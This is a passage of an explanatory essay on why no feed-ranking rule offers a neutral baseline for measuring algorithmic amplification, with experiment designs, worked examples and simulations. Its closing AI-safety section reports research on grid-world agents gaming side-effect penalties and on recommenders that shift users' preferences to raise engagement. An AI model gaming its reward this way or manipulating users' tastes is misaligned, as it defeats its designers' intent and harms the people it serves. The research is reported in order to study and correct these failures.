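Researchers could also switch 10% of users to a chronological feed in some cities and 90% in others. Comparing people who kept the algorithmic feed in both kinds of city would show how other people's switching affected them, since their own setting would be the same.

Friendships that cross city boundaries would weaken both designs. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) point out in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* that experiments on clusters of users lose statistical power as networks become denser. City experiments also suit Facebook better than X, where many people follow national figures. A national newspaper would probably not write different headlines for half the country's cities, so measuring its response might require switching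 whole countries or language groups.

A platform could study how authors learn by randomizing them instead of their readers. For example, it could stop counting predicted replies when ranking posts by a random group of authors, for everyone who might see those posts. If these authors became less provocative than other authors over the following months, the change in ranking would be the cause. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that this is harder than an ordinary test because the platform has to rank the two groups' posts by different rules and then merge them into one feed.

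The groups also compete for the same attention, so an experiment can show an effect that would disappear if everyone were switched. Suppose two equal groups of authors normally get 50 views each, and a new rule applied to one group raises its views to 55 and lowers the other's to 45. The experiment would show a 22% advantage, but if the platform applied the rule to everyone, each group would get 50 again.

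Most of these designs need a platform's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that a few companies can't meet the world's research needs through case-by-case collaborations, and suggests open platforms as an alternative. Mastodon, for example, consists of separately run servers, so researchers could randomize whole servers if their administrators agreed. But national newspapers and campaigns would have little reason to change their posts for such a small audience, so the experiment would mainly measure how ordinary users influence one another.

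## Whether any ranking rule is a neutral baseline

Even if an experiment switched a whole country's feeds, its results would depend on the baseline it used. The usual baseline is the chronological feed. Newest-first order is itself a ranking rule, though many people regard it as the absence of an algorithm, and it gives some accounts more space in the feed than others. Every other rule that people have proposed as neutral does the same. The chronological feed still has advantages as a baseline, mainly that it is simple and hard to manipulate.

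### Why an effect needs two rules

Let Y(A) be the average outcome, such as the gap on the feeling thermometer, among people whose feeds follow rule A. The effect of A compared with rule B is

effect(A, B) = Y(A) − Y(B)

Researchers can measure Y(A) without choosing a second rule, but a reading of 52 degrees reflects upbringing, television and everything else that affects how people feel about the parties, as well as the feed. To find the feed's contribution, they have to subtract what the reading would have been under a second rule, B. "The effect of the algorithm" is therefore undefined until someone specifies B.

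A platform can't remove a feed's ranking rule without putting another in its place, because a list always has some order. The effect of a ranking rule therefore has no obvious baseline, unlike "the effect of aspirin", which people understand as a comparison with taking no aspirin. Deactivation experiments remove the whole feed, which takes away much more than the order.

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with a named alternative, assuming that users behave the same way under both. In their view, no baseline is universally correct, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a particular post. They also want researchers to state the period that a result covers, since users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt.

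Rule A also needs a definition. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich point out that "the algorithm" usually means the model that ranks the main feed. Search, account suggestions, moderation and hand-written business rules also affect what people see. A company can change any of these during an experiment, as Meta did with its control feed in 2020.

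### Three posts out of 26

Suppose a user follows a news outlet that posts 20 times a day, an activist who posts five times and a friend who posts once. The user opens the app once a day, at no fixed time, and reads three posts. The platform predicts a 1% chance that the user will react to any given post from the outlet, 5% for the activist and 10% for the friend. The table shows how many posts the user reads from each account on an average day.

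| Rule | Outlet | Activist | Friend | Expected reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| One post per account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Highest predicted engagement | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |

In the first row, each of the 26 posts has a 3 in 26 chance of being among the latest three, so the outlet gets 3 × 20/26, or about 2.3 places. A new post arrives about every 55 minutes, so the friend's post drops out of the top three in less than three hours.

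Engagement ranking shows the user almost nine times as many of the friend's posts as newest-first order does, but the same number as a rule of one post per account. Whether the algorithm "amplifies" the friend therefore depends on the baseline. The activist gets about three and a half times as much room as under newest-first order and twice as much as under one post per account, while the outlet loses all its places in both comparisons. The claims about the activist and the outlet are stronger because both baselines support them. Someone could still invent a rule that reversed them, such as showing only activists, but few people would have reason to care about that comparison.

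The rules also reward different behaviour. If the outlet doubles its output to 40 posts a day, newest-first order gives it 2.6 of the three places and cuts the activist from 0.6 to 0.3. This is the crowding Mosseri complains about. Under the other two rules, the outlet gains nothing from the extra posts.

### Every order maximizes some score

If the top post in a list of 26 gets 26 points, the next gets 25, and so on down to 1, sorting the posts by points reproduces the list. Any fixed order therefore maximizes some score, in the sense that it puts the highest-scoring posts where readers are most likely to look. Newest-first order does this for the time stamp, and a random order does it for randomly drawn numbers. Formally, a chronological feed maximizes a score just as an engagement-based feed does.

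Critics of engagement ranking can still have grounds to object to it even though every feed optimizes something. For any order of posts, someone can write down a score after the fact that the order maximizes, just as a stone rolling downhill can be described as minimizing its height although it has no goal. The existence of such a score therefore doesn't show how the order was produced.

A more informative test changes the user's reactions while keeping the posts and the followed accounts the same. If the user starts replying to the activist's angriest posts, an engagement-based system predicts more engagement with similar posts and shows more of them, while a chronological feed stays the same. The engagement-based system can learn that angry posts draw replies from this user even if nobody at the company intended it to.

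Some feeds fall between purely chronological order and ranking by machine learning. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes one that Facebook used around 2010. Its EdgeRank formula scored each item by its age, its type and how much the user seemed to want updates from the person who posted it. Engineers set the weights for types such as photos and text by hand, and estimated the user's interest with a hand-written formula that included recent interactions. The feed was roughly chronological and used no machine learning, but it still responded to what the user did.

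A company could also use optimization to choose a rule that doesn't respond to individual users. If it tested 20 simple rules and kept the one that earned the most from advertising, that rule would ignore each user's clicks, but the company would have chosen it for its effect on all users' behaviour. Newest-first order didn't originate this way, but if a platform kept it only because it earned the most in such a test, it would be harder to say that the platform wasn't optimizing.

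### Three meanings of "neutral"

A ranking rule can be neutral in the sense that nobody designed it to favour any kind of content. Engagement ranking is arguably neutral in this sense. Narayanan interprets Facebook's leaked documents as showing that its engineers meant the system to be neutral towards all posts except those that broke the rules or came close, and that they used data to determine what people wanted so that they would not have to take a position. In his view, this rewards people who are good at provoking engagement or who benefit from users' prejudices. For example, if users react more to posts by men, a system with no information about gender can still promote men.

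Neutral can also mean having no effect on who sees what, but no rule is neutral in this sense when people read only part of their feed. Instagram has said that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. The newest-first order and the times when people opened the app determined which 30% they saw.

A small adjustment to a ranking rule can have a large effect. In a simulation by Narayanan, a post spread through a network as users passed it on. Reducing each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold because the post no longer got beyond the author's immediate network. Narayanan stresses that the exact numbers don't matter, but the simulation illustrates why a rule that departs only slightly from a baseline isn't necessarily close to neutral.

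The remaining meaning of "neutral" is fairness to everyone involved, but the parties have different interests. Giving every post the same chance produces the first row in the table above, where the outlet gets most of the room. Giving every account the same space produces the second row. If reactions are a good measure of what the reader wants, fairness to the reader produces the third. A feed with only three places can't do all of these.

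Rules that treat everyone alike can also have very unequal results. One of the examples that Daphne Keller, a lawyer who worked at Google until 2015, gives in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) is a rule that no account may add more than 10% to its followers in a day. An account with a million followers could gain 100,000 in that time, while an unknown activist with 100 followers who films a police shooting could gain ten.

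### What the usual candidates favour

In 2021, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to make platforms liable in some cases for what their algorithms promote. As Lum and Lazovich explain, the bill exempted posts shown newest first, posts ranked by overall popularity, and content that users had explicitly looked for. The exemptions suggest that the sponsors considered all three neutral, although they would produce very different feeds.

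| Baseline | Gives more room to | Carries over from earlier ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first, followed accounts | Accounts that post often, or just before the user looks | The accounts people follow |
| Random, from all posts | Whatever people post most | The kinds of posts that authors learned to write |
| Most popular | Accounts with large audiences, and organized campaigns | The reach that produced the likes |
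| Users' stated preferences | Posts that users already agree with | Tastes that formed on earlier feeds |
| Users' own choice of rule | Depends on the rule, and on the default for people who don't choose | The options the company offers |
| Status quo | Whatever the current system favours | Everything |

Keller expects a purely chronological feed to show more "borderline" posts, which almost break a platform's rules. People write these posts because they attract reactions, and a platform with a chronological feed can't rank them lower. The larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources in Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 is consistent with this. What counts as borderline depends on the platform's rules. Keller points out that if a platform bans full nudity, users will see more partial nudity.

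Even for a random feed, someone has to decide what to draw at random, and that decision affects how often each account appears. In the example, drawing from all 26 posts gives the outlet a 77% chance of each place, while drawing an account first and then one of its posts gives it a 33% chance. Both methods are random, and there is no more reason to call one neutral than the other.

Ranking by popularity can reverse the order that predicted engagement would give. Suppose the outlet has a million followers, the activist 20,000 and the friend 200, and everyone reacts at the same rates as the user in the example. A typical post from the outlet then gets 10,000 reactions, one from the activist 1,000 and one from the friend 20. All three places go to the outlet, whose posts interest this user least. Ranking by popularity also gives more reach to accounts that are already popular. Narayanan reports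 that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views.

Organized groups can manipulate popularity too. Keller reports that Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, spends most of its moderation effort on spam and coordinated voting. An earlier campaign pushed the White House home page to the top of Google's results for "miserable failure". To measure what ordinary users find popular, a platform has to decide which votes are authentic. This is easy when the activity comes from a network of bots, but harder when it comes from a boycott or a hashtag campaign such as #MeToo.

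When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained many fewer angry posts, but also fewer posts from the other political side. Someone may consider that feed neutral if they think a feed should satisfy its reader, but not if they think it should expose people to disagreement.

Keller prefers letting users choose the ranking rule. Other organizations could supply the rankings, so that one person might use their church's and another Fox News's. If an author lost readers, it would be because those readers chose not to listen, which is easier to defend than a company's decision. But if users' choices serve as the baseline for measurement, B differs from person to person and changes whenever they do. Keller also accepts that more choice doesn't help people who worry about what others will choose.

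Companies usually test a new version of a feed against the current one. This shows whether an update changed anything, but it can hide gradual change. If ten updates in a row each raise the number of hostile posts by 5%, each test shows only that 5% increase, even though the number rises by 63% overall.

People also disagree about what the status quo is. When Twitter users sued Donald Trump for blocking them, they argued that open access was the platform's default and that he had chosen to embrace it. Trump's lawyers presented the block button as part of Twitter's normal operation and argued that the plaintiffs were demanding a right to "amplify" their speech by replying to him.

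### How past ranking enters the baseline

Lum and Lazovich built a simulation to see how much past ranking, by influencing whom users follow, could distort measurements of amplification. The interests of its 100 accounts all varied at random in the same way. In each round, every account posted a number representing its current interests, and the algorithm showed each user the posts closest to the user's own number. The algorithm also gave an arbitrary group of accounts an undeserved boost. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw.

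After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divided the number of times the boosted accounts appeared in the algorithmic feeds by the number of times they appeared in chronological ones. A result of 1 means no amplification. If the algorithm had been fair until then, a large boost produced a result of about 4. But if the boost had been there from the start, the result was 1, whatever the boost's size. If the boost was now much smaller than before, the result fell below 1, so accounts that still had an unfair advantage appeared to be at a disadvantage.

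Suppose a boost raises some accounts' share of the places in a feed from 10%, which would be fair, to 40%. If users follow a random selection of what they see, about 40% of the accounts they follow will be boosted ones. A chronological feed will then also give those accounts 40% of the places, so the ratio of their share in the boosted feed to their share in the chronological feed will be 1.

Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the distortion is probably weaker outside the simulation. Lum and Lazovich kept the simulation simple because only a simple world has a baseline that everyone would accept as neutral. But the mechanism does occur in practice, since the X experiment found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. A null result against a chronological feed can therefore hide an advantage already built into that feed.

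The problem is more serious for some studies than others. Milli and colleagues took the newest posts from accounts that people had followed while using a ranked feed, so their baseline includes any past favouritism. The distortion should be smaller for Twitter's long-running holdout group. Lum and Lazovich consider the study of that group the best measurement of amplification on a real platform so far.

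They also propose measures that don't use a chronological baseline. For plainly harmful posts, a platform can count how many people see them. For unfair distribution, it can measure how unequally views are spread across groups and check that readers remain satisfied. The count needs no baseline because it makes no claim about what the algorithm caused. The inequality measure does use a baseline, equal shares, but this standard is explicit and doesn't change with past follows.

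### The case for newest-first order

The best argument for a chronological feed is that outsiders can check it. A user can compare the times on two posts and see whether the platform followed the rule. With engagement ranking, a post may be low in the feed because the user is unlikely to react to it or because the platform reduced a weight in its ranking formula, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Keller, who is sceptical of most proposals to regulate amplification, grants that a chronological feed would remove many opportunities for mischief in how platforms rank posts.

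A chronological feed is also predictable. Following an account adds its posts and unfollowing removes them, whereas users can't predict how pausing on a video will change an algorithmic feed. A company also can't make a chronological feed slightly more provocative to improve its quarterly results without visibly breaking the rule. This doesn't make the feed fair to a friend who posts once a day, but it limits what a company can change in secret.

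The company keeps some control, however. It can use search and suggestions to influence whom people follow, and it decides what to remove as spam. It also has to decide how to treat reposts. Keller asks whether an item reposted by 50 accounts that a user follows should appear once or 50 times. Showing it 50 times would follow the rule strictly but make the feed tedious, while showing it once would hide what the other 49 accounts did.

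Narayanan adds that people usually use "chronological feed" for one that includes reposts, like Twitter's before 2016. Reposts let a post travel far beyond its author's followers. Without them, it would reach only those followers. A law or an experiment that specifies chronological order therefore also has to specify whether the feed includes reposts. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* notes that the idea of a chronological feed makes most sense where there is one central ranked feed and a clear set of followed accounts, as on Twitter, and less on Facebook.

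Narayanan's main objection is that people now follow far more than they can read, so a large platform couldn't compete with only a chronological feed. That is a reason not to impose one on everybody, but newest-first order can be a useful baseline for comparing algorithms even if it is a poor default feed. It provides a shared reference, as sea level does for surveyors measuring heights. It is less stable than sea level, though, because the posts and the followed accounts can change completely over ten years while the rule stays the same.

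### The same problem in AI safety

Researchers in AI safety encountered this problem while trying to stop software agents from causing damage that their instructions don't mention. An agent with the task of carrying a box across a room, for example, should not break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

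total reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and a baseline state

The constant β determines how much side effects matter compared with the task. The researchers tested several baselines in small grid worlds, where the agent moves from square to square and learns from its rewards.

One possible baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In a test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so under some versions of a penalty for departing from the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this had nothing to do with its task. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

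The researchers then compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In this test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put it back on the belt to break.

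Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. This removed the incentive to put the vase back, but in its simplest form the baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, doing nothing at that later step would not have saved it, so the agent receives no penalty. The researchers corrected this by projecting the results of both acting and doing nothing forward in time. They acknowledge that another problem remains. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

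All of these baselines have rough counterparts in research on feeds:

| Baseline for an agent | Counterpart for a feed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The user's tastes on joining | Treats ordinary changes, such as a new hobby, as the feed's doing |
| Never having acted | The same user without any ranking since joining | Treats benefits of ranking as side effects to undo |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | Switching a long-time user to newest-first order today | Leaves the follows that came from past ranking in the baseline |

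Switching off the algorithm for existing users, as Meta did in 2020, is closest to the last row. A platform that did nothing would show an empty screen, so, as with the car on the winding road, somebody has to specify what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, but they note that such baselines are hard to define without knowledge of the particular task.

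*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues worry that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A system that completely replaced a user's tastes would still score highly as long as the user kept clicking.

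To detect such changes, they need to know how the user's preferences would have developed otherwise. Their ideal baseline is a user who could see and absorb all the available content and had full control over their own development. No such person exists, so they use the preferences that a user would develop with random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts". They also compare the user's preferences with those the user started with.

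The table compares four recommenders tested on simulated users. It shows how much users would value the recommended items, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalties for shifting preferences | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
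| Long-term, with penalties for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without penalties looks best if judged only by users' preferences after it has changed them. Judged by their initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Adding penalties corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommenders' higher scores in the last two columns are not surprising, since their training rewarded those scores. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences, which may not be true of every real platform.

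Both baselines have weaknesses. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, a beginner's learning to enjoy difficult chess videos counts as a suspicious change. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and don't want a system that keeps people as they are. The random baseline allows for change, but random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation, they moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the engagement-based recommenders. On the Indian platform TipTop, a random feed showed more toxic posts to people who had been seeing few. A penalty based on that feed could make a recommender less likely to shield them from such posts.

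Carroll and colleagues treat the random baseline as a region they trust "somewhat", without claiming that it is neutral, and want people to investigate systems that stray far from it. This more modest use of a baseline is easier to defend, although it will also flag some harmless systems. A follow-up, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and the researchers conclude that the problem may have no straightforward solution.
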